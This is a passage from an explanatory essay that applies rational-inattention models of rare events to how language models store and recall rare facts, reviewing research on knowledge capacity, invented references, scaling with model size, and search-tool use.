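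After an ignored outcome happens, she thinks the two possible outcomes are equally likely to come next, so her preparation for each has only a 50% chance of being useful. She prepares less well for each than she did for the likely outcome in calmer times, though at least as well as she did for the rare one, which she had ignored. In the version with many outcomes, Sundaresan finds that uncertain agents prepare worse on average even though they spend more on preparation in total. Her confidence returns gradually if likely outcomes follow, and another surprise sets it back. If the right-hand side of the condition is at least 0.5, she never prepares again after an ignored outcome happens.

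The model reproduces the behaviour of the VIX, an index of expected stock-market volatility, which jumped after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the collapse of Lehman Brothers and then stayed high. If the model instead penalised mutual information, the investor would be equally uncertain after every outcome, so uncertainty would not spike. The match is suggestive, but investors may also stay nervous after a disaster because the world has become more dangerous. Sundaresan deliberately rules that out by assuming that the underlying process never changes.

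High stakes can still attract attention in this model, because its probabilities are already weighted by how much each outcome matters. But Sundaresan argues that people neglect a sufficiently unlikely event whatever the stakes, and gives the example of people who don't worry about meteors.

An extension lets the investor also buy information to sharpen her current beliefs before the next outcome arrives. If her confidence is below a level p̄, she raises it to p̄; otherwise she buys nothing. When the information's cost is low enough, she returns to p̄ immediately after every surprise, and the long spells of uncertainty disappear. When the cost is high, p̄ lies below her usual confidence, and the spikes in uncertainty remain but are smaller. In both cases, she still prepares more for likely outcomes than for rare ones. Information bought on the spot can therefore make up for a lack of preparation,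 but only up to a level that depends on its cost.

### Judging a risk from a few imagined outcomes

Time can also limit attention. In Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu's *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, people imagine only a few outcomes before they act. A person who imagines outcomes in proportion to their real probabilities will usually miss rare disasters. Suppose riding a motorcycle without a helmet carries a one-in-a-million chance of losing a billion, and every other outcome gains or loses at most 1. The expected loss is about 1,000, but she would have to imagine nearly 700,000 rides to have an even chance of thinking of the accident.

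She does better by imagining each outcome o with a probability proportional to

p(o)·|Δu(o) − E[Δu]|,

where Δu(o) is how much better or worse off the action leaves her if o occurs, and E[Δu] is the average over all outcomes. She then gives less weight to the outcomes she has deliberately over-sampled when she adds up the results. Statisticians call this importance sampling. This choice of probabilities makes her estimate vary as little as possible from one attempt to the next when she draws many samples. With only a few, the estimate is biased, but the bias can be worth accepting.

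Russian roulette with a six-shot revolver shows why. Lieder and colleagues give survival a value of 1 and death a value of minus one billion. A person who sampled outcomes at their true frequencies would need 51 samples to decline the game at least 99.99% of the time. With the weighted rule, one sample is enough, because it will almost certainly be death. A person relying on that sample would judge the game to be about six times as bad as it is, but would correctly decline to play.

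To sample extreme outcomes more often, as the rule requires, a person must already have some idea which outcomes are extreme. The rule also uses E[Δu], which is the quantity she is trying to estimate. Lieder and colleagues suggest that she uses the average result of similar past decisions in its place, and that extreme experiences leave stronger memories, which come to mind more easily. Thinking on the spot therefore still depends on what she has stored beforehand, and she cannot sample a kind of disaster that she has no memory or other knowledge of.

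To test the theory, Lieder and colleagues asked 100 people online how many American adults had experienced various events in 2015, and excluded 22 who failed attention checks. Across 37 events, participants tended to overestimate an event's frequency more when they judged the event more extreme (rank correlation 0.46). They overestimated murder by a factor of about 160 and suicide by a factor of about 10, but divorce by only 27%. However, they did not significantly overestimate some extreme events, such as a major injury or serious illness, which they rated almost as extreme as murder.

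The correlation doesn't isolate the effect of extremity, because murders are also rare and heavily reported, and guesses about very small numbers are easily too high. Memory experiments by Madan and colleagues, which the paper also cites, are more persuasive on this point because people recalled extreme outcomes more often than moderate outcomes that had occurred equally often.

These results are compatible with the letter experiment. Misreading a letter was equally bad at every position, so participants had no reason to favour the rare ones, whereas murder is much worse than divorce. But someone who overestimates how often dams fail may still not know what to do when one does.

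### A hypothesis about stored knowledge and look-up

These models were not built to describe language models, but together they suggest a hypothesis about them. Storing facts in a language model's weights (the parameters that training adjusts) resembles paying attention in advance, while working through a problem step by step or looking up a document resembles paying attention on the spot.

If the analogy holds, what a model can recall from its weights should depend heavily on how often a subject appeared in training, as the allocation rule for advance plans implies. Its accuracy should depend much less on frequency when it can consult a good source. Sundaresan's top-up result suggests more specifically that easy look-up would bring rare subjects up to roughly the same level as moderately common ones, while making little difference to subjects the model already recalls well.

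The analogy is weaker in some respects. Looking something up requires a source, so somebody else must have attended to the subject in advance. The habit of checking also takes up space in the weights, though it may be worth the space because one general habit can serve thousands of rare subjects. Recognising when to check could be harder. *Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression* (Walsh, 2026) describes a system that holds two beliefs with the same 90% confidence, one from a clean source and one from a fragile source. When mistakes have serious consequences, the system should act on the first belief and verify the second. If it has stored only the confidence level, it cannot tell which to verify. A language model with little stored knowledge of a rare danger might likewise answer from memory because nothing in the question seems to need checking.

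It is also unclear how much capacity a model would need to check for danger. A model that checked every request would use capacity on ordinary requests too, which is closer to Woodford's cost function than to mutual information. In that case, rare dangers could be neglected even at the moment of use. Experiments that give models a source can test part of the hypothesis, and a study of invented references on rare topics provides some evidence on retrieval. A useful test would separate cases where the model had to decide to consult the source from cases where it was given the right document.

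## Language models trained on rare biographies

If storing facts in a language model's weights resembles planning in advance, a model with limited capacity should leave out the facts that come up least often. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They generated biographies of fictional people, each with five attributes such as a date of birth and an employer, and mixed them into ordinary web text. Because the people were fictional, a model could know their attributes only by storing them from the biographies.

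The experimenters controlled the mixing ratio r, the share of biographies in the training text. They trained models with the design of Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, then tested how many attributes the models could recall.

At a given r, models below a critical size recalled very few of the biographies, while models above it recalled most. At a given size, a model recalled almost nothing until r reached a critical value, and then quickly recalled more as r rose. This critical value was lower for larger models.

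Longer training did little to help a model below the threshold. At r = 0.2, a model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing after training on each biography about 3,000 times. By contrast, in *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) trained models on similar biographies without web text, and 1,000 exposures to each fact were enough to fill the models' capacity.

Gu and colleagues also found a threshold when they replaced the biographies with a simple mathematical task, calculating the slope of a line through two points, so the effect is not limited to arbitrary facts about individuals.

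### Filling a knapsack

Gu and colleagues explain the jumps with the knapsack problem, in which a hiker with a limited bag must choose the most valuable set of items that fits. If the items are small, a good method is to pack them in order of value per kilogram, highest first. For a language model, the weight of a fact is the number of bits it takes to store, and its value is how much knowing it reduces the average log loss.

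Suppose a fact contains b bits that the model could not otherwise guess, and it appears with frequency f. Storing it takes b bits of capacity and reduces loss by b bits each time it appears, or f·b on average. Each bit of capacity therefore reduces average loss by f bits, so a learner that minimises log loss should store the most frequent facts first and stop when it is full.

A hypothetical training set of one million documents shows how this produces a jump. It includes 200,000 biographies of 10,000 people, with each person appearing 20 times. The other 800,000 documents are web pages, which contain 50,000 facts that each appear more than 20 times. If a biography takes as many bits to store as a web fact, a model with room for 40,000 items stores only web facts. A model with room for 60,000 stores those 50,000 web facts and all 10,000 biographies.

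Changing r has a similar effect. The table assumes that the frequency of web facts falls with their rank raised to the power 1.4.

| Share of biographies, r | Biographies stored, room for 40,000 items | Biographies stored, room for 60,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 15% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0 | 10,000 |
| 25% | 0 | 10,000 |
| 30% | about 6,000 | 10,000 |
| 35% | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Longer training doesn't change which facts get priority for the model's limited capacity. If the model is trained on ten million documents instead of one million, each person appears 200 times instead of 20, but the competing web facts also appear ten times as often. This would explain why 3,000 exposures did not help the 70-million-parameter model.

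The dam operator's preparation for a flood also began at a threshold, but it then grew gradually because each bit was worth less than the one before. But storing the ten-thousandth biography saves as much log loss as storing the first, so once biographies are worth storing, all additional capacity should go to them until all of them are stored. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026), a later theoretical treatment of invented answers, likewise explains that the best allocation can shift abruptly because the mixing ratio changes how much loss each unit of capacity can remove.

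### Fewer people, or shorter biographies

If frequency determines what a model stores, it should be possible to improve recall without a larger model or a higher r. Gu and colleagues found two ways to do this.

The first was to discard some of the biographies at random and repeat the rest more often. In the example above, suppose the experimenters remove half of the 10,000 people and keep r at 20%. Each remaining person then appears 40 times. Only about 30,500 web facts are more common than that, so the model with room for 40,000 items can store all 5,000 remaining people, whereas before it stored none of the 10,000.

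The second was to rewrite the biographies compactly and add the short versions to the training text. A list of attributes takes fewer words than a paragraph, so the same share of the text can mention each person more often without leaving anyone out.

The same reasoning would apply to adding text about rare disasters to a training set. A small model might learn nothing from a little text about each of a thousand kinds of disaster, but it might learn about a hundred kinds if the same total amount of text covered only those.

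### Why the critical ratio follows a power law

Gu and colleagues' theory predicts that the critical ratio falls as a power of model size. The reason is that a few facts on the web are very common and a great many are rare. Suppose the k-th most common fact has a frequency proportional to k^(−s), where s describes how steeply frequency falls. A model with room for C web facts stores the top C, so the most common fact it leaves out has a frequency proportional to C^(−s). A biography has to be at least that common to earn a place. If there are N people, each has a frequency proportional to r/N, and the web facts have only the remaining 1 − r of the text. The critical ratio r* therefore satisfies

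r*/(1 − r*) ∝ N·C^(−s).

When r* is small, it is roughly proportional to C^(−s). With s = 1.4, a model that needs r = 20% to learn the biographies would need only about 1% if it were ten times larger.

The exponent s also determines how quickly the loss falls as models grow. The facts a model leaves out contribute a total loss proportional to C^(−(s−1)), so the critical ratio falls with an exponent one greater than that of the loss. Researchers can therefore estimate the frequency cutoff from ordinary training curves, without testing a model on rare facts.

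Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) made an estimate of this kind in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*. They trained models on FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, and compared the fall in loss with the curves for synthetic data with known skew. They estimated that s is between 1.35 and 1.5. If the derivation above is right, making a model ten times larger lowers its cutoff frequency by a factor of 22 to 32.

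That is a large improvement, but it also means a model has to be about five times as large to learn facts that are ten times rarer. Pan and colleagues checked for a cutoff in real knowledge with PopQA, a question set that includes many obscure facts. They used the popularity of the answer as a stand-in for how often the fact appeared in the training text. Small models failed on the less popular facts even after sufficient training, while larger models could recall facts further down the popularity ranking. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) report that recall in released models also depends on model size and on how common a topic is, though those comparisons are observational.

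### Grammar first, then facts in order of frequency

Pan and colleagues start from the idea that a body of text can be compressed into two parts, a model of its patterns and a record of everything the model fails to predict. If the model must be small, it should contain the patterns that shorten the record most. Grammar comes first because it helps predict every sentence. Widely repeated facts come next, then rarer ones, and whatever doesn't fit in the model stays in the record.

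The theory treats text as the product of a fixed set of grammatical patterns and a growing stock of facts. For an ideal learner trained on n sentences, the upper bound on excess loss due to grammar falls roughly as 1/n, while the bound for facts falls as n^(−(1−1/s)). At s = 1.4, ten times as much text cuts the grammar bound to about a tenth but the facts bound only to about half.

They also ask how an ideal model of limited size would divide its capacity between groups of facts. If group i comes up with frequency pᵢ, and mᵢ bits of storage leave an excess loss of Dᵢ(mᵢ) each time, the model should minimise

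Σ pᵢ·Dᵢ(mᵢ), subject to Σ mᵢ ≤ C,

where C is now measured in bits. This is the dam operator's problem with many regimes instead of two. When each additional bit shrinks Dᵢ by a constant factor, the solution also has the same form as hers. Groups above a cutoff frequency all end up with about the same expected loss, pᵢDᵢ, and groups below it get no capacity. Among the facts that the model does store, it will still do worse on the rarer ones each time they come up.

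The theory was tested on models trained on fictional biographies in which some people appeared far more often than others. A model with 7.2 million parameters never learned facts that appeared fewer than 508 times in the data, however many times it went through the data, and gave invented answers instead. A fact can therefore appear hundreds of times and still be too rare for a model to learn. The cutoff depends on the model's size and on everything else in the training text, so 508 is not a general threshold.

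When everyone appeared equally often, the loss instead stayed almost flat until models reached a critical size, dropped sharply, and then flattened again. Pan and colleagues suggest that small models had nothing to prioritise because no person was more common than another, while somewhat larger ones learned a few attributes of almost everybody. An uneven distribution thus let models improve steadily as they grew, but they learned less about the people who appeared least often.

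### What log loss counts

Plain log loss does not measure harm, so high stakes cannot make up for a fact's rarity as they could for the dam operator. Only frequency makes a fact more valuable per bit, unless developers reweight the loss by stakes, as in the experiment with a chest X-ray classifier.

How much a model stores about an event depends on how often the event appears in the training text, which can be very different from how often it happens. Nuclear accidents are rare, but people have written a great deal about Fukushima, so a model may store more about a famous disaster than about a common equipment fault that few people write about. The catastrophes a model is most likely to neglect are those rarely mentioned in writing, perhaps because they happened somewhere with little press coverage or have only come close to happening.

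So far, this concerns the details of an event. Log loss also affects the probability that a model gives it. Suppose an event has a true probability p of 1 in 10,000, and a model puts it at q, 1 in a million. The average extra loss from the error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

p·log₂(p/q) + (1 − p)·log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The first term is 0.00066 bits. The second is −0.00014 bits, because the model gives slightly too high a probability to nothing happening, which lowers its loss whenever nothing happens. The total is about 0.0005 bits per prediction. Over 10,000 predictions, a model that understated the danger a hundredfold would lose only about 5 bits, the same as from guessing five coin tosses.

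Underestimating the event's probability even further would add little to the average penalty, which would still be only 0.0015 bits if the model put the probability at 1 in a billion. But if the model put it at zero, the penalty would be infinite when the event occurred, and so would the average. Log loss therefore heavily penalizes ruling out anything that can happen, but penalizes errors in small probabilities only very weakly.

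It also penalizes exaggeration much more than understatement. A model that put the same event at 1 in 100 would be wrong by the same factor in the other direction, but would lose 0.0137 bits per prediction, about 26 times as much. For someone deciding whether to reinforce a dam, understating the risk could easily be the worse mistake.

### How much a parameter can store

The knapsack explanation requires a real limit on storage, which several groups have tried to measure. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that models store about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appears 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appears 100 times. The second figure matters for rare facts because it suggests that models use their parameters less efficiently when facts appear less often.

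Later estimates are of the same order. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn and can only be memorized. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the figure only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits held no additional information about the data.

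In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest model that could perfectly memorise a given set of random facts. Each fact linked two items through a relation, as in "Paris is the capital of France". For the larger sets, from 1,560 to 49,920 facts, the models stored between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter.

Basareh and colleagues emphasise the more optimistic result that the number of facts a model can memorise grows exponentially with its width (the length of the list of numbers it uses to represent each word). But this result leaves out the table that stores one such list for every item. In the experiments, that table grew with the number of facts and held 99% of all parameters for the largest set. Counting those parameters brings the result back to the familiar figure of about 2 bits. It is unclear whether the growth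 would still be exponential with a fixed vocabulary, which most language models have.

At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with seven billion parameters could store about 1.8 to 3.2 gigabytes of information, well below the 14 gigabytes its parameters take up.

Models need less capacity to store facts that follow from other facts. Basareh and colleagues found that smaller models sufficed when the data contained symmetric relations, such as "is a sibling of", or relations that combined two others, as "grandmother" combines "mother" and "parent". Likewise, the operator needed less separate study to plan for floods when floods resembled normal times. A model could therefore learn about a rare event despite the frequency cutoff if the event's consequences follow from common knowledge and the model learns the connection in training.

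### Where training falls short of the ideal

All of these derivations assume that training makes the best use of the available capacity. There is considerable evidence that it doesn't.

In the same storage experiments, Basareh and colleagues also tried tuning only the learning rate and the batch size, as some earlier studies had. The models then needed far more parameters for large sets of facts and no longer benefited from symmetric or combined relations, so ordinary training failed to use capacity that the models had. Even with better tuning, learning slowed dramatically as models approached the smallest workable size. The experiments also allowed up to 40,000 exposures per fact, which is more than any rare event gets in web text.

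Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026), in *Cram Less to Fit More*, tested models on more facts than they could hold. The models recalled fewer facts than their capacity allowed, whereas an ideal learner would fill its capacity with some of the facts and ignore the others. The shortfall was worse when some facts were much more common than others. Removing some facts from the training data and evening out the frequencies of the rest brought accuracy up to the capacity limit.

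A model can fall short in accuracy even when it has minimised log loss. Suppose an attribute has 200 equally likely values. A model with half the capacity needed to store everyone's value could learn the exact value for half the people, or narrow it down to about 14 candidates for each person. Both options halve the log loss, but the first gets about half the answers right and the second only one in 14. When frequencies are uneven, an ideal learner has a clear reason to concentrate on the common facts, so the larger shortfall that Ye and colleagues found in that case is good evidence of wasted capacity.

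The result on real text is more ambiguous. A model with 110 million parameters learned 1.3 times as many facts from a pruned version of Wikipedia as from the full version, and matched a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the full version. Pruning may have reduced waste, but it also changed how often the remaining facts appeared, and even an ideal learner would have responded to that change.

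What a model memorises also depends on when the data appears in training, which the knapsack model leaves out. *Position* (2026), which argues for more research on how models develop during training, cites evidence that models memorise most readily 10–20% of the way through, even though they have more unused capacity earlier. They also gradually forget what they learned early on unless it appears again.

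Forgetting could also explain Gu and colleagues' threshold. At a low mixing ratio, a model reads a lot of web text between two encounters with the same biography, and may lose what it learned from the first before it reaches the second. Training for longer adds encounters but doesn't bring them closer together, so 3,000 exposures might fail for this reason too. Both remedies shorten the gap, so their success fits either explanation. Replacing the web text with an equal amount of very repetitive text could separate the two explanations, because it would keep the gaps the same but greatly reduce competition for capacity. If the models then learned the biographies, limited capacity would be the better explanation.

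The order in which models learn facts is even weaker evidence of a capacity limit. *Data Value in the Age of Scaling* (2025) describes models trained on a mixture of real and synthetic text that learned common knowledge first, reached a plateau, and learned rare knowledge later. Its theory places the start and end of the plateau at particular amounts of training data, without reference to model size. A learner with unlimited capacity would also learn common facts first, because it encounters them sooner. The stronger evidence for a capacity limit is that rare facts stay unlearned after many repetitions and that larger models learn them from the same data.

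*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports a similar threshold for small language models on another task, comparing two entities. The models never developed the correct procedure when 0% or 0.01% of the training text demonstrated the task, but they learned it at 1%. This supports the idea of a critical mixing ratio, although the models may have failed at 0.01% only because they saw too few examples.

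For a period early in training, the models that failed to learn the comparison gave answers that depended on how common the entities were. They then developed a strong bias based on the entities' positions in the question and kept it for the rest of training.

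## Invented references on rare topics in 38 language models

The biography experiments used fictional people and fairly small models. Companies rarely publish the training text of widely used models, so outsiders can't count how often a fact appeared in it. Researchers can still ask these models for facts that are easy to check, choosing some subjects that people have written a lot about and others that they have written little about.

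In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith and colleagues asked 38 language models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from health, on which the research index OpenAlex lists about 8.5 million works, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, on which it lists 32. The models produced 8,913 references. The automated service SourceVerify searched for each one and scored how well its title, authors, year, venue and identifier matched the records it found. A language model then gave each reference a second score for relevance. The product of the two scores is the reference's quality, between 0 and 1.

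Smith co-founded SourceVerify, so his four co-authors tested it against human judgement. Its verdicts matched the raters' 94% of the time, and it never classified an invented reference as real. It missed 17 real papers, all of which the models had cited with some mistake.

### Recall by model size and topic

Smith and colleagues fitted a curve to 16 models from four families, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters:

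quality = σ(1.48·log₁₀ P + 0.46·log₁₀ S − 5.19).

P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of works on the topic, which stands in for how often the topic appeared in training. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The curve gives these qualities:

| Works on the topic | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
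| 32 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

On this curve, making a model ten times larger compensates for a topic having about 1,650 times fewer works. The training curves suggested a much smaller factor, between 22 and 32, but that factor applied to the frequency of a single fact. When a topic has ten times as many papers, each paper isn't mentioned ten times as often, because much of the extra text is about other papers. The two results would agree if a tenfold increase in papers made each one a little under three times as common.

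Larger models also recalled less-cited papers. Among the correct references, the median paper had 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Even the largest open model in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the rarer topic, although their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures are far outside the range of the data.

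Size alone explains 42% of the variation across the 384 combinations of model and topic, and adding topic frequency raises this to 60%. Smith and colleagues report that size explains 74–94% within individual families, but those fits use the average scores of only three to six models. When they fitted the averages of all 16 models in the same way, size explained 79%, so looking within families improves the fit less than it appears from the headline figures.

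Much still depends on how developers train a model. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32 and Qwen3 8B scored 0.05, although they are the same size.

### Signal and interference

Smith and colleagues explain the curve with a signal-to-noise ratio. A model has to represent more concepts than it has independent dimensions, so the representations overlap. When it recalls one concept, it picks up interference from the others. If the model has N effective dimensions for storing facts, the typical overlap is about 1/√N, so a hundred times as many dimensions would cut the interference to a tenth. A concept's signal grows with how often it appeared in training, and the model recalls the concept if that signal exceeds the interference.

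They derive the curve from this account by assuming three power laws: signal strength with frequency, effective dimensions with parameters, and the frequency of individual facts with the number of works on a topic. Their data reveal only combinations of the three exponents, so they can't check each assumption separately. They chose the S-shaped function because it keeps quality between 0 and 1, and they say the data are consistent with it but don't rule out other functions. They expect the power law between effective dimensions and parameters to fail for very small models. The number of works is an imperfect measure because it reflects both how often a topic comes up and how many facts there are to learn about it.

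The smooth curve is consistent with the knapsack explanation, in which a model either stores a fact or leaves it out. A topic contains both famous and obscure papers, so if models began storing different papers at different sizes, average quality would rise gradually as models grew, even if each paper's threshold were sharp. The study therefore supports the influence of size and frequency but doesn't settle how models store facts. Some of the apparent effect of size may come from other differences between newer and older models.

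### Measuring the tail in closed models

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, first released in April 2026, Bojie Li, the chief scientist of Pine AI, reasoned that if larger models recall rarer facts, then recall of rare facts should indicate how large a closed model is. Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, on subjects such as the founding years of museums and the specialities of little-known computer scientists. Li set the tiers using six "landmark" models of increasing size. A question belongs to tier six, for example, if the sixth landmark answers it and the fifth doesn't. Tier seven contains the questions that none of the landmarks could answer.

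The first version of Li's paper estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, found that Li's code raised negative tier scores to zero, contrary to what the paper stated, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems lowered the estimates for the top models from about 10 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li conceded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

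In the revised version, Li removed 89 flawed questions and the penalty for wrong answers. Across 93 open models, the logarithm of size explains 91% of the variation in accuracy, and a tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

Open models of a given size did not get noticeably better at these questions between 2023 and 2026, although they improved quickly on reasoning tests. This finding held up in every check that Sturb and LawrenceC tried. It supports the idea that there is a limit on how many facts a parameter can hold, because better training methods would otherwise have raised recall along with reasoning.

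The leading models of mid-2026 could also answer some questions about very rare topics. GPT-5.5 answered 67% of tier-six questions, compared with 44% for GPT-5. The best models answered 22–28% of tier-seven questions, though Li attributes part of that to lucky or partly informed guesses.

Fame helped models more with names than with dates. For the best-known places and institutions in the test, models got the name right 73% of the time and the founding or opening year 47% of the time. For the most obscure ones, the figures were 30% and 26%. According to Li, each fact needs enough mentions of its own, and people mention a famous bridge thousands of times but rarely say when it opened. A model might likewise get many facts about a dam right but give the wrong year for its failure.

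### Why models invent instead of staying silent

When the smallest models in Smith and colleagues' study failed, they still produced text that looked like references. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 first-author surnames in 236 references, and one of them, "Smith", appeared in all 24 topics. Larger models more often cited a real paper with some details wrong.

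Even a small model learns the format of a reference, because it is the same in every field. If the model hasn't stored the details of an obscure paper, log loss still rewards it for continuing the reference with a surname and year that would be likely in real text.

The instructions also encouraged invention. Smith and colleagues told the models to provide only the list, without commentary or questions, which left little room for a model to indicate that it could recall only three papers. Only one of the 912 combinations of model and topic produced a refusal, from GPT-5 Nano on biometric voter registration.

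Li's questions left models more room to decline, and models differed widely in how often they did. Of the questions that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini failed to answer correctly in the three hardest tiers, 98–99% received wrong answers rather than refusals. For GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, the figure was 3–4%. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 85% of tier-five questions and had an overall accuracy of 51%, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15% and had an overall accuracy of 73%. Li thinks that most of this drop in accuracy comes from refusing rather than from knowing less.

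### Telling facts from falsehoods with too few bits

Guo and Li (Jingwei Li, not Bojie Li) prove in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable when memory is limited. They treat knowledge of facts as a membership test, in which a model classifies a claim as inside or outside the set of known facts.

Suppose there are a million plausible claims about who wrote which paper in which year, and 1,000 of them are true, with no pattern to show which. Storing the exact list of true claims takes about 11,400 bits, or 11.4 bits per true claim. Now suppose the model has only 4,000 bits.

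The model could store an exact list of 305 facts and reject everything else. It would then never accept a falsehood, but it would also reject the other 695 facts.

Alternatively, the model could use a rule that accepts some claims and rejects the rest. The rule could come from a huge numbered collection, in which each rule accepts a random one-sixteenth of all claims. The chance that a given rule accepts all 1,000 facts is (1/16)^1000, or 2^(−4000). A collection of about 2^4000 rules therefore probably contains one that does, and writing down its number takes about 4,000 bits. With that rule, the model recognises every fact but also accepts about 62,000 falsehoods.

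In general, if a model has b bits per fact and must accept every fact, the smallest share of falsehoods it can accept is

q = 2^(−b).

The number of plausible falsehoods doesn't appear in this formula, but it greatly affects how many bits an exact list needs. With a trillion plausible claims, 4,000 bits would be enough to list only 116 facts, while the rule would still recognise all 1,000 and reject 15 of every 16 falsehoods. At zero bits, q is 1, so a model that has stored nothing about a rare topic has no basis for rejecting any plausible claim about it.

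The model can also assign a probability of zero to any claim the rule rejects, since those claims are certainly false. It can't distinguish between the claims the rule accepts, so it should assign them all the same probability. If half the claims it has to judge are true, that probability is 16/17, or 94%. The model then assigns 94% to every fact and to 62,000 falsehoods. Guo and Li prove that when facts are rare among plausible claims, this pattern is the only optimal one under log loss for a given amount of memory. Requiring a higher probability before the model answers doesn't help, because any threshold that excludes the falsehoods also excludes the facts.

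A model can still invent less if it forgets some facts. For yes-or-no decisions, the memory needed per fact is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between how often the model accepts facts and how often it accepts falsehoods. With the same 4,000 bits, a model that recognised only half the facts could accept about 980 falsehoods instead of about 62,000. Accepting none takes more and more memory as the number of plausible claims grows.

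### What would weaken the theorem

The high confidence in the example depends on the mix of claims. If claims were drawn evenly from the whole million, only one in a thousand would be true, and the best probability to assign to the accepted ones would be 1.6% instead of 94%. The model still couldn't distinguish the facts from the accepted falsehoods, but it would give them all a low probability. The model therefore invents claims confidently only if true claims are common among those that count in training. That is plausible for language models, since most references in published text are real.

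The theorem also assumes that facts follow no pattern, that there are finitely many of them, and that everything else is false. If the model could infer some facts from others, it would need fewer bits. The theorem also weights all facts equally, although some come up far more often than others in ordinary text. Finally, it concerns judging claims presented to the model, whereas a model asked for references has to produce the claims itself. An inability to recognise falsehoods would still make it harder for the model to filter out its own inventions.

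Guo and Li tested the prediction by training tiny networks to distinguish 15,145 random strings of letters from all other strings. The networks gave some false strings the same high confidence as the true ones, and used only about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for their error rates. When the training put little weight on recognising true strings, however, confidence spread out more than the theory predicts. They also fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter language model to recognise 10,000 real book numbers or random identifiers, and it used 14–22% more information than the minimum.

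Putting more weight on recognising facts made the small networks accept falsehoods much more often. Guo and Li therefore advise developers to emphasise rejecting falsehoods during training. They also note that a model with an external source no longer depends on its own memory, which is the idea behind treating look-up as a form of on-the-spot attention.

### Thinking longer about a rare fact

Thinking at the time of use can help only if the model has stored the relevant information. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate facts that models have not stored from facts they have stored but can't recall. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave 13 models the text leading up to each one. If a model could complete the text correctly, or answer a question placed at the end of it, they counted the fact as stored. They then asked about the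 same fact without the lead-in.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts by this measure, but without reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all facts. Rare facts were especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and recalled 63% of those it had stored. For the most-viewed fifth, it had stored 99.5% and recalled 85% of those. When it could reason before answering, recall rose by 20 percentage points for the rare facts and by 11 for the popular ones.

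This seriously challenges the idea that large models fail on rare facts because they lack the capacity to store them. Limited capacity still seems to matter for smaller models, since the share of facts not stored fell from 85% to 23% as Gemma 3 models grew from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. It may also matter for rarer facts than these, because even a seldom-viewed Wikipedia page is fairly prominent text. The storage test is also lenient, because a lead-in of about 100 words may narrow down the possible answers, so a model could complete it with fewer stored bits than it would need to answer a short question.

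Other results suggest that reasoning has little effect on recall of rarer facts. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly, but only 5–20% of those they had not stored. In Li's test, reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 2.3 percentage points across 30 pairs of models, but gave no benefit in tier seven. For scholarly references, reasoning raised the score of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model but lowered the scores of the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions.

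### Looking it up, and noticing the need to

A search tool can supply a fact that the model never stored. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, gave five commercial models 200 questions about news from November 2025, after the models' training had ended, and 200 questions about widely known facts. The models could answer, decline or search. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions and on only two of the 200 questions about widely known facts. Searching raised their accuracy on the news questions to 83%, from 37% for GPT-5 mini and 24% for Grok 4 Fast.

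Mistral Small searched on 39 of the news questions and answered 38 of them correctly, but it didn't search on the other 152. It declined to answer 90 of those, so it had apparently detected that it lacked information that a search could have supplied.

The study was small, used older models and ran each question once. It also tested missing information rather than inattention, because the models could not have learned the news in training. The difference matters because many of the news questions contained a cue to search, such as a year or a word like "recent". Pathirage and Srijomkwan scored models from −1 to 1 on whether they searched and answered correctly when they needed to. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored about 0.84 on questions with such a cue and less than 0.6 without one. A question about an obscure dam failure in 1923 would contain no hint that the model's knowledge was out of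 date.

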